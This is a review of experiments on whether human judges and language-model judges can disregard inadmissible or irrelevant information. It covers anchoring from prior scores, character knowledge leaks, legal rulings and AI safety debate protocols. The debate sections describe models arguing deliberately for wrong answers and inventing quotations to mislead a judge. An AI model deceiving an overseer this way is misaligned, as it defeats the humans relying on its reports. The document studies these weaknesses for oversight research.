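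In the settlement scenario, a delivery truck had hit a 31-year-old schoolteacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, so participants had to decide only the damages for pain and the loss of the arm. They were asked to imagine that they had presided over failed settlement talks, and some were told that the teacher's lawyer had made either a low or a high demand. The materials reminded them that the talks were inadmissible. The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high one nearly tripled it. These averages are unstable, since the two control groups read almost the same case and their average awards still differed by nearly $600,000. The medians moved much less, but the whole range of awards shifted toward the demand. The random "prior score" given to AI graders had a similar effect, although a real demand, unlike a random score, carries at least some information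 about the plaintiff's losses.

In one scenario, a consultant named Jones claimed that, over breakfast, the head of a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. The studio head had since had a stroke and could not testify, but a waitress thought she had overheard the promise. Some judges also read part of a recorded conversation in which Jones told a lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit, which was close to conclusive evidence against him. Two-thirds of these judges ruled that the recording was privileged, but most of those still found against Jones. Some wrote that they would withdraw from such a case, including one who added a "recuse self" box to the form and ticked it.

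In the third scenario, a student accused of sexually assaulting another student at a party said that she had consented. The defense offered witnesses to her sexual history, which Arizona law excludes. The conviction rate was 29 percentage points lower among participants who excluded this testimony than in the control group. In an earlier version of the case, only 4 of 33 control participants had convicted, which left too little room for the testimony to lower the rate, so the researchers strengthened the prosecution's evidence. They caution that the testimony closely matched the defendant's account, and that a less similar history might have had less effect.

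Participants chose whether to exclude the testimony, so the 35 who did may have differed from the control group. This is unlikely to explain the result. Even if all 13 who admitted the testimony would have convicted without it, we would expect about 30% of the other 35 to convict, but only 20% did. More likely, people who admit evidence for the defense already lean toward acquittal, in which case the comparison understates the testimony's influence.

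The old convictions had the least certain effect. The plaintiff was a mechanic injured by a defective lawnmower or snowblower who had been convicted of swindling retirees, most recently 14 years earlier. Judges who excluded this record tended to award him less, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.075). One $10 million award narrowed the gap by raising their average, which would otherwise have been about $530,000. The fraud may have made the judges doubt his account of his pain, or they may have disliked him.

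In the sentencing scenario, federal district judges sentenced a man for possessing methamphetamine. The guidelines recommended 78 to 97 months. Prosecutors had promised not to use what he told them while cooperating, but then asked for a longer sentence because he had revealed that he helped make the drug and that a 15-year-old girl had tried it. Thirteen of the 15 judges refused. Their sentences averaged 85.9 months, about eight months above the bottom of the recommended range. Granting the request would have added at least 73 months under the guidelines, so refusing it kept out most of the information's effect, though not all of it.

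### Items that did not

The confession came from a man charged with robbing a convenience store. The other evidence was weak: a partial license plate match and a cashier who thought his voice sounded like the robber's. Police ignored his two requests for a lawyer, and two hours later he wrote a confession containing details they had not given him. All but one of the 54 participants who read this version excluded the confession, and they convicted at nearly the same rate as the control group.

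With groups of this size, the confession could still have raised the conviction rate by as much as 18 percentage points, but even that would be a smaller increase than laypeople's results suggest. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, laypeople who received a plain instruction to disregard an illegal wiretap still had odds of convicting about 3.6 times as high as without the wiretap. The same increase in odds here would have produced a conviction rate of about 43%, roughly twice the actual rate. The cases differ too much for an exact comparison, but the trial judges seem to have been better at disregarding the evidence.

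In the search scenario, a police officer noticed what he believed was the smell of burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. The control group decided whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. The other participants learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder, and they decided whether he'd had probable cause beforehand. Knowing what he found made little difference to their rulings. Laypeople did less well at this in Casper's study of lawsuits over police searches. The participants here were acting as gatekeepers rather than fact-finders. The result suggests that a gatekeeper can sometimes rule on an item without being swayed by what it proves, but it doesn't show that the same person could then disregard the item when deciding guilt.

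### Why the results differ

Both of these scenarios involve constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference. They see no reason why trial judges would take lawyer-client privilege less seriously than a suspect's right to a lawyer. They suggest instead that the judges resisted inadmissible evidence when a higher court was likely to review the result. An appeals court can easily examine a guilty verdict or a finding of probable cause, but it seldom changes an award for pain or a sentence within the recommended range. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and say that testing it would take more data.

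They also consider explanations specific to each scenario. Trial judges may habitually reject vague claims about the smell of drugs, whatever the police later find. In the robbery case, participants may have become more convinced of the man's guilt but demanded stronger proof to compensate. They would then have adjusted their verdicts but not their beliefs, like the mock jurors in Kerwin and Shaffer's experiment.

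Judges who failed to ignore inadmissible evidence may have been unwilling rather than unable. A judge who has heard Jones admit that nobody promised him a credit might refuse to reward him for claiming otherwise. The settlement demands are better evidence of inability, because no obvious idea of justice would lead a judge to award less after a low demand and more after a high one.

Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, tried to rule out the wish to reach the right result as a motive by using false information. They gave reports of two armed robberies to professional judges in Belgium. One speaker gave the true evidence and another gave seven false statements, and participants knew which speaker was which. In one report the false statements made the crime look worse, for instance by suggesting that the robber was a regular offender. In the other they made it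 look less serious. The false statements affected the participants' decisions and their memory of the cases. A wish to reach the right result can't easily explain this, since nobody has a reason to rely on a statement they know to be false. But the false statements were scattered among 27 true ones and used the names of the people in the case, so some participants may have lost track of which statements were false, a problem that a trial judge ruling on a single recording does not have.

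### Does expertise protect a decision?

Only one experiment before 2005 had tested how inadmissible evidence affects trial judges. In *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information on judges*, Landsman and Rakos (1994) gave trial judges and adults eligible for jury service the same civil case. The case included evidence that the defendant had taken safety measures after the injury, which courts exclude as proof of fault. Participants learned that another trial judge had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence still influenced both groups by similar amounts.

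Wistrich and colleagues point out that judges may resist a ruling imposed by someone else, and that this could have exaggerated the effect on the trial judges. In most of Wistrich and colleagues' scenarios, participants made the ruling themselves, and several kinds of evidence still influenced them. Making the ruling oneself may therefore help, but it is not enough protection. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to let some trial judges make the ruling and give others a colleague's ruling on the same item.

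Based on the participants who admitted each item, a rough estimate of r, the exponent for residual influence, is about 0.84 for the privileged conversation and 0.55 for the sexual history. For laypeople who heard the plain instruction about the wiretap, the exponent was 0.51. These estimates don't suggest that the trial judges had an advantage with these two items, but they depend on the 12 and 13 people who admitted them. In the scenarios where the researchers checked, participants with more years on the bench were not significantly better at ignoring the item.

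Evidence can also affect how professionals interpret later evidence. In a German experiment, judges and prosecutors read a file that pointed to a particular suspect and then assessed an eyewitness. They rated the same conditions for observing the crime as worse when the witness's testimony contradicted the file. The effect was small, but a further study with students suggested that this was not because of professional training.

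Expertise therefore seems to protect only some decisions. Trial judges may also be poor at telling which ones, so Wistrich and colleagues suggest that they should sometimes withdraw from a case even when they don't feel influenced.

### Written cases and real judgments

Participants ticked a box or wrote down a figure, without hearing witnesses or giving reasons. In a real trial, other evidence might weaken the effect of an excluded item. A real trial judge also has stronger motives to follow the rules and to stop a dishonest claim, which can conflict. The written format might have made the confession easier to ignore, since acquitting a fictional robber has no consequences.

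Having to give reasons may help if people expect it from the start. Pantazi and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people judged a defendant more harshly when they received the incriminating evidence first. This effect disappeared among people who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their decision, but persisted among those who learned this only afterward. An AI judge that gives its score first and explains it later is more like the second group.

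But a trial judge who had heard Jones's recording could still reject his claim in writing by citing only the waitress's poor memory. Appeals courts also seldom reverse verdicts over mistakes about evidence. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990, when federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials. Such mistakes led to 30 reversals, 16 of them because the trial court had wrongly admitted evidence.

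### Must the two jobs go to different people?

Wistrich and colleagues recommend assigning two trial judges to a case. One would handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence, and the other would decide the outcome. They could swap roles in the next case. The drawback is that both judges must learn the case. A committee of New York lawyers credited the opposite arrangement, in which one judge keeps a case throughout, with reducing a federal court's civil caseload by nearly 40% in three years.

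A separate gatekeeper would also make mistakes. A third of the judges who read the disputed conversation ordered its disclosure, although the researchers thought it was probably privileged, and 27% of those who read the sexual history admitted it. If these judges had been ruling for a separate fact-finder, the fact-finder would have received the evidence and been free to use it. Wistrich and colleagues prefer clear rules of exclusion to flexible standards, partly because standards encourage lawyers to show the court more material of doubtful admissibility.

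The experiments support having someone who has not seen the inadmissible item decide the case. With human judges, this requires a second person, since a trial judge can't unlearn what the item revealed. With a language model, designers can have the same model rule on the item in one prompt and decide the question in a fresh prompt that leaves the item out.

Courts that can't keep inadmissible evidence from the fact-finder can still limit its effect by narrowing the fact-finder's discretion. The sentencing guidelines left little room for the defendant's disclosures to add to his sentence. Wistrich and colleagues recommend similar schedules for damages, where a single number from the settlement talks had moved awards by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

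## Experiments with language models told to disregard information

A limited search found no experiment using the full three-group mock-jury design on language models. The closest is Kapetanovic and colleagues' work on random prior scores, which tested a warning to ignore the score. Such experiments are easier to run on models than on people because researchers can give a model the same case hundreds of times with one line changed, and nothing carries over from one reading to the next.

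### A random score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. For each task, a model that was not a judge wrote one answer of moderate to good quality. Eight AI judges graded this same answer under three conditions: with a plain prompt, with a note that the answer was a revision, and with the full metadata, which added an attempt number and a random prior score to that note.

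Each AI judge graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies. That made 192,000 attempts, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the full metadata prompt with the plain one. An answer needed a score of 4.0 to be accepted.

| AI judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
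|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

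A meaningless block of metadata cut Claude-4.5-Sonnet's acceptances by more than one answer in five. The intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of these 20 tasks. Grading the same answer 100 times gives a precise average for that answer but no information about other answers.

The effect was weakest in code review, at about −0.05, compared with close to −0.3 in the other three categories. This may be because code offers firmer grounds for a score than a short story does.

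In a closer look at one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full metadata. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. A grader that treated the score as evidence would have treated 1.0 as a much worse sign than 3.9, so here the model seems to have reacted to the presence of a poor review and not to how poor it was. Rounding or softening the score would not have helped. But the full metadata also contained an attempt number, so the experiment does not show which part of the metadata caused the drop.

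Less is known about how such material affects a model's internal computation. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research that traced anchoring on numbers to a model's shallow layers, which process the text first, and found that the usual remedies did not remove it. If a number has already affected how the model processes the answer, telling the model to ignore it may not undo all of its effects. This resembles the story model of jurors, in which an excluded fact has already changed how they understand the other evidence.

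### What the warning did

The researchers tested the warning on one summary, with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero as the judge. They also tested a prompt that required step-by-step analysis of each criterion.

| Prompt | Average score without metadata | Average score with metadata | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Warning to disregard the metadata | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
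| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

The usual three-group design would have been misleading here. It would have compared scores of 4.245 without the metadata, 3.817 with it, and 4.043 with both the metadata and the warning, so the warning would have seemed to remove about half of the metadata's effect. But the warning also raised the score by about 0.26 when there was no metadata to disregard, so it made GPT-4.1 grade more generously without reducing the metadata's effect. Mock-jury experiments seldom include this fourth group, which gets a warning but has nothing to disregard, because it would be odd to tell jurors to ignore testimony that nobody gave. Developers can easily include it when they test an AI judge.

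With the standard prompt, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on the prior one, but it was still almost half a point lower than without the metadata.

The warning worked better on data from a company that checks messaging campaigns against its rules. People had labeled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older AI classifier had labeled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 labeled all the messages again, in some conditions with a wrong earlier verdict in the prompt. The researchers used the classifier's own verdict if it was wrong and otherwise replaced it with a randomly chosen wrong label.

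| Messages | Prompt | Correct without earlier verdict | Correct with earlier verdict | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 219 the classifier got right | Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | −7.8 |
| 219 the classifier got right | Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 |
| 222 the classifier got wrong | Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | −10.4 |
| 222 the classifier got wrong | Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | −7.2 |

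The warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy on messages the classifier got right. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a modest loss is possible. GPT-4.1 switched to the planted label on seven of the 163 messages it had labeled correctly, but corrections on other messages offset these errors.

For the messages the classifier got wrong, the earlier verdict kept about half of its influence after the warning (r ≈ 0.48 on the exponent scale used for jurors). That is close to the figure for laypeople told to disregard the wiretap, though probably by coincidence.

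The warning worked for some labels but not for the summary's score, possibly because it stops the model from copying an earlier verdict but not from reacting to the fact that there was one. A planted label misleads the model mostly when the model copies it, while a low score can mislead it just by showing that an earlier reviewer was dissatisfied.

The two kinds of output also differ in how far the text determines them. A message usually gives some basis for deciding whether it breaks the company's rules, but little in a summary determines whether it deserves 4.0 or 4.5. A slight influence therefore changes the score, but it changes a label only if the case is close. This would also explain why the classifier's real mistakes, which were plausible and involved difficult messages, were harder to disregard than random wrong labels. The experiment did not test either explanation.

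A result from one model and one summary can disprove the claim that a warning always works, but it can't show how often warnings fail. The narrow interval around −0.457 comes from 500 gradings of the same text, and another summary might give a different result. The 219 messages are more varied, but they come from one company and the test used one model. All eight models in the main experiment date from 2024 or 2025, so newer AI judges may behave differently.

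### Characters who know too much

In games and simulations, a language model often writes a character's lines from a full description of the scene, including things the character can't perceive. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models keep that information out of what the character says. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks the character, who doesn't understand Spanish, what the mechanics said. The model has to answer without using its own knowledge of Spanish.

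A reply might mention the warehouse by luck. Zhang therefore gave each of 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place, and calculated:

net use = share of replies that use the scene's own fact − share that use its twin's fact

Guesses cancel out because a guess is as likely to match one twin as the other. If every reply reveals the hidden fact, net use is 100 percentage points.

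Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked the models directly what the character could perceive, ten of the 11 answered correctly about language in at least 87% of scenes, and nine did so about hearing. In the scenes where models answered correctly about language, net use was still 68 points. One reply included both a denial of understanding and a detail from the speech: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

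Stating the boundary more clearly, with a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language, lowered net use by 33 points, but six models still had net use between 39 and 69 points. Larger models were not always better. In one family, net use rose from 14 points in the smallest version to 83 in a version about ten times its size.

Proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9. They also passed on what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew. That fell to 3 points when Zhang set the model to reason for longer.

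This good behavior sometimes depended on prompt details that should not matter. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. Four changes combined raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Developers who have tested an instruction in one prompt template should therefore retest it whenever the template changes.

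Zhang also tried withholding the information. A program gave the model only what the character could perceive, and replaced hidden events with their visible part, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the open-weight models and four kinds of hidden information, average net use fell from 61 points to zero, and models reported permitted information as often as before. Deleting hidden events also stopped the leaks, but in the four models that Zhang compared, characters then mentioned the visible part in only 32% of replies, against 100% with the rewritten version. Like Old Chief's offer to concede his conviction, the rewritten line supplied the useful fact without the harmful detail.

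Models filtered information less reliably than the program did. Zhang asked them to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This cut net use by 65% on average, but two models included the hidden facts in 91% and 53% of their lists when the character couldn't understand the speech. When models wrote the filtered scene, they often removed too much. Their use of permitted information fell by 29 points for speech the character understood and 41 points for private messages the character had received. With the program's version, both drops were under 4 points.

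These results support using a separate gatekeeper, but the program's task was unusually easy because the scene data recorded exactly who could hear, see and understand each event. A gatekeeper in a debate has no such record to consult when deciding whether an argument is unfairly prejudicial.

Role-play also differs from judging. The companion's question often invites the model to reveal the hidden fact, and readers can see when it does. A prior score that an AI judge was told to ignore can still lower the judge's own score by half a point without any visible sign. The low rates for proprietary models show that they can avoid *mentioning* a fact, which may be easier than keeping it from affecting a score.

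In some of the leaks, the models may be continuing a pattern from fiction. Zhang points out that stories often tell readers what the characters have missed. When Zhang asked the models to write the line as the scene's author instead of as the character, they leaked almost as much.

In one of Zhang's tests, which comes closer to judging, four open-weight models had to choose which of two places a character should search. Moving the hidden object to the other place raised the share of choices for that place by 49 to 63 percentage points, so the hidden fact influenced decisions as well as dialogue.

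### When models ignored what they should

Results from legal experiments are more favorable. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. In some versions, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others the defendant ridiculed the court and showed no remorse. The versions also differed in whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

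The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, but the federal judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man. GPT-4o showed no significant difference, but it upheld the conviction less often when the earlier decision pointed toward reversal.

This result does not hold for every model or every prompt. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models, some of which could process the whole case file. In eight such tests (four models at two temperatures each), the models favored the sympathetic defendant three times, favored the unsympathetic one once and showed no effect four times. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because it had received summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o received the agreed facts and the briefs word for word, and these contained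 the details about the defendant's character.

The role given in the prompt also affected GPT-4o's answers. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, it was more likely to approve of convicting the sympathetic man, the opposite of what the federal judges tended to do.

Written reasons would not have revealed these effects. Sympathy affected the federal judges' decisions, but they never mentioned it in their explanations. Posner said in a lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what drives its decisions either.

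Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case, in which a passenger badly hurt in a car accident sued the friend who had been driving. Her losses for pain and similar harms came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the decision-maker had to choose which state's law applied. A court in Wyoming had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both people lived. They also made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic, for example by describing one of them as a paramedic or a drug dealer.

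By this definition, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time, and GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. Sympathy did not significantly affect the judges, GPT-5 or any of the other seven models that Posner and Saran tested. This is weak evidence that models can disregard sympathy, because the sympathetic details did not noticeably sway the judges either.

The damages cap is a better test, because the federal judges did seem to react to it. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran think that some of them found the cap unfair to a badly injured woman. GPT-5 applied the cap exactly when the law required it, while some older models avoided it much as the federal judges did. However, Posner and Saran argue that South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate decisions.

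Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect record, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed the law only half the time. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, even when Wyoming's rule required something else. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested their warning on GPT-4.1, which is another reason not to assume that newer models would respond to it the same way.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the best evidence that an instruction can control what a model takes into account. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored considerations of justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. The human participants balanced the two. Prompting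 the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but requiring them to give reasons had little effect.

These models could set aside sympathy and justice, while GPT-4.1 couldn't set aside a prior score, because a clear legal rule identifies the facts that matter. Someone who applies the law of the place where the accident happened needs to know only where that was, so the driver's job is irrelevant. The warning about prior scores also included an instruction to rely only on the rubric, but a rubric leaves much more room for a number to influence the result. Two of the models in the car accident experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, likewise followed Wyoming's firm rule more often than South Dakota's looser standard. This fits the advice of Wistrich and colleagues to narrow a fact-finder's discretion, which developers could do by replacing a score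 from 0 to 5 with specific questions about the answer.

Excluded evidence is often harder to ignore than sympathy because it helps answer the question. A reliable confession is evidence of guilt even if the police obtained it illegally. No model in these legal experiments was asked to disregard something so informative, and no model read an item that was later ruled inadmissible. The experiments show that many models can apply a rule without being distracted, but an instruction to disregard evidence requires more than that.

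### Evidence order and defendants' statements

Other experiments show that procedure can influence a model even when all the evidence is admissible. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (*Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, 2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came last. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or after each passage. Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople had rated the same cases in an earlier study.

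| | Final rating, innocence passage last | Final rating, guilt passage last | Difference | Difference with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

People and models gave more weight to whichever passage came last. The effect was much smaller in the newer model than in GPT-4o, but still present. Asking for a rating after the first passage increased the effect in all three groups. In GPT-4o, the interim rating also raised the final guilt rating, whichever passage came last.

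Bessis and colleagues tried three other prompts, in which they cast the model as a legal expert, told it to reason carefully, or told it to be ready to justify its answer. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points but did not eliminate it, and the other two prompts made no reliable difference for that model. Across both models, the prompts had limited and inconsistent effects.

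Withholding a passage can't solve this problem, because the fact-finder needs both. But developers can avoid asking an AI judge for a provisional score partway through. They can also run the judge twice with the passages in opposite orders and average the ratings, which courts can't do with a jury.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to a mock-jury experiment on models. Wu used a language model to write 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practicing lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then played jurors with different backgrounds and political views. They decided each case with and without an emotional statement by the defendant, producing 432,000 verdicts. A human expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

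Depending on the model, the statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged. On average, it made verdicts harsher in 15 of the 20 models, sometimes because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission. The average effects ranged from 0.55 points more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher with Qwen3. The statement was more likely to help defendants whose backgrounds suited the juror's politics. Some changes may also reflect ordinary variation between runs of the same model.

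Wu told the jurors to consider the statements, so the experiment does not test whether models can disregard them. It includes two of the three groups in the mock-jury design: jurors who never saw the item and jurors who could use it. A researcher could add the third group, jurors who read the statement and are then told to disregard it. The results also suggest that a gatekeeper can't easily predict which side an item will help, since the same statement may make one model more lenient and another harsher.

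### Knowledge that a gatekeeper can't remove

So far, the information to be disregarded has been in the prompt, where a gatekeeper could have deleted it. A language model also has information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. If a gatekeeper removes a news report from the evidence but the model was trained on that report, the weights may still contain information from it.

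Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how such knowledge affected 13 AI judges on four sets of questions. Each judge had to decide whether a candidate answer matched a reference answer. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a false one, so a judge following its instructions had to accept answers that matched the false reference and reject correct answers. The table gives some of the results for science questions, where the false reference was the answer to another question in the same set.

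| AI judge | Accuracy with the correct reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidate answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. A judge that relied only on its own correct knowledge instead of the false reference would score close to 0%. GPT-4o's 49.8% suggests that it rejected most answers, including those that plainly matched the reference. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, so it must sometimes have accepted true answers that contradicted the reference.

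When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that matched what the AI judge already believed, the judge lost almost no accuracy. The judges could therefore follow the procedure, and they made errors because the reference conflicted with their own knowledge. References to famous people caused more errors than references to obscure ones, presumably because the models had stronger associations with famous names. Step-by-step prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

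Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as general, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets. Model size did not explain the differences, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning before answering is not a dependable remedy. It helped Qwen-3-30B a great deal, but in the experiment on prior scores, step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to the metadata.

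An AI judge that relies on knowledge in its weights may prevent an incorrect grade by noticing that a reference is wrong. But a reference can be newer than the model, and a judge that trusts its training over an updated answer will mark correct answers wrong. An AI judge in a debate has a similar problem when it has to decide from the admitted evidence but already has a view about the answer.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing the names in a case, so that the model is less likely to recognize it. The war crimes experiment did this by replacing the real defendant with fictional ones. Developers can also choose a model whose training ended before the events. Courts do something similar when they select jurors who have not followed the news about a case.

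It is harder to confirm that a model doesn't know something. Kansas's highest court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, but the file that GPT-5 received in the car accident case treated the cap as current law. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the opening of the court's decision and asked it to continue the text. It could not, and they found no sign that knowledge of the decision had affected the results. But a model can know what a decision held without being able to recite it, so GPT-5 may have known that the cap was gone and followed the file anyway.

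A more direct check is to ask the AI judge the disputed question before giving it any evidence, as Lee and colleagues did to find out what each judge believed. If the model already has a confident answer, withholding evidence from its prompt will not make it an uninformed fact-finder, and the developers may need a different model.

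## Debate experiments and what reaches the judge

Researchers can ensure that a fact-finder doesn't already know the answer by asking about a story the fact-finder has never read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Two people who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a third person who had not read it decided which was correct. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept this design but used language models as debaters. People judged some of the debates and models judged others.

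The judge in these experiments learns about the story only from the debaters, one of whom defends a wrong answer. The researchers therefore had to write rules about what could reach the judge, and several of these work like rules of evidence.

### How the quotation check works

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were genuine. The average debate showed the judge only 3.5% of the story.

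Khan and colleagues used a program to check each passage that the models marked as a quotation. It removed punctuation and capitalization from both the passage and the story, then labeled the quotation verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. Human judges saw the two kinds in different colors, while AI judges saw them in different tags, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

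The program checks only whether the quoted words appear in the story. If the story says "Nobody had told her the ship was safe," the quotation "the ship was safe" passes. A quotation with one miscopied word fails, even if the debater is honest.

A quotation that fails the check still reaches the judge with a warning label, so the check works like telling a jury to disregard evidence. Deleting the quotation would be safer in one respect, but the judge would not learn that a debater had invented evidence. That information is useful to the judge, and judges in the earlier experiment usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. A gatekeeper could instead replace the false quotation with a note that the debater had quoted words that are not in the story.

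Other rules did withhold information from the judge. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse, so their software rejected or cut arguments over 150 words. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had finished. A slow reply is evidence of lying, but the researchers wanted to measure what judges could learn from the arguments.

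Both teams compared debate with "consultancy," in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Experiment | Debaters or expert | Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
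| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and AI judges were right 48% of the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. GPT-4, for example, was bad at persuading people of wrong answers. When it argued alone for one, human judges chose the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the dishonest expert was a person.

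### What the check contributes

Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only if debaters can offer evidence that the judge can trust, since otherwise the dishonest side could make up its own version of the story. This is plausible, and 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. But neither experiment compared debates that had the check with debates in which the models' quotations went unchecked.

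Khan and colleagues ran two tests that come close to testing this. In one, AI judges saw only quotations, only arguments, or both, and they did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. The arguments-only condition removed the quotations along with the check, so the test can't separate their effects.

The other test changed only the labels in finished debates on 150 questions. For example, the researchers relabeled one side's verified quotations as unverified. With an early version of the AI judge's prompt, this did not affect accuracy, because the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the dishonest side lost its verified labels and low when the honest side did.

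The label therefore affected the verdict only when the prompt made the AI judge pay attention to it. Even then, the researchers report, AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations. The test also shows that a gatekeeper's mistakes can turn an AI judge against honest debaters. This happened when the judge trusted labels that falsely marked genuine quotations as unverified.

The test still doesn't measure how the check affected the debaters, who wrote these arguments knowing that a program would check their quotations. They might have invented more quotations otherwise. To measure the full effect, researchers would need to run new debates with and without the check.

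### When both sides keep to the facts

A quotation check is of little use if both debaters already keep to the facts. Researchers at Brown University examined this situation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), using debates about detective stories. Each language model described the scene, accused its own suspect and then gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story.

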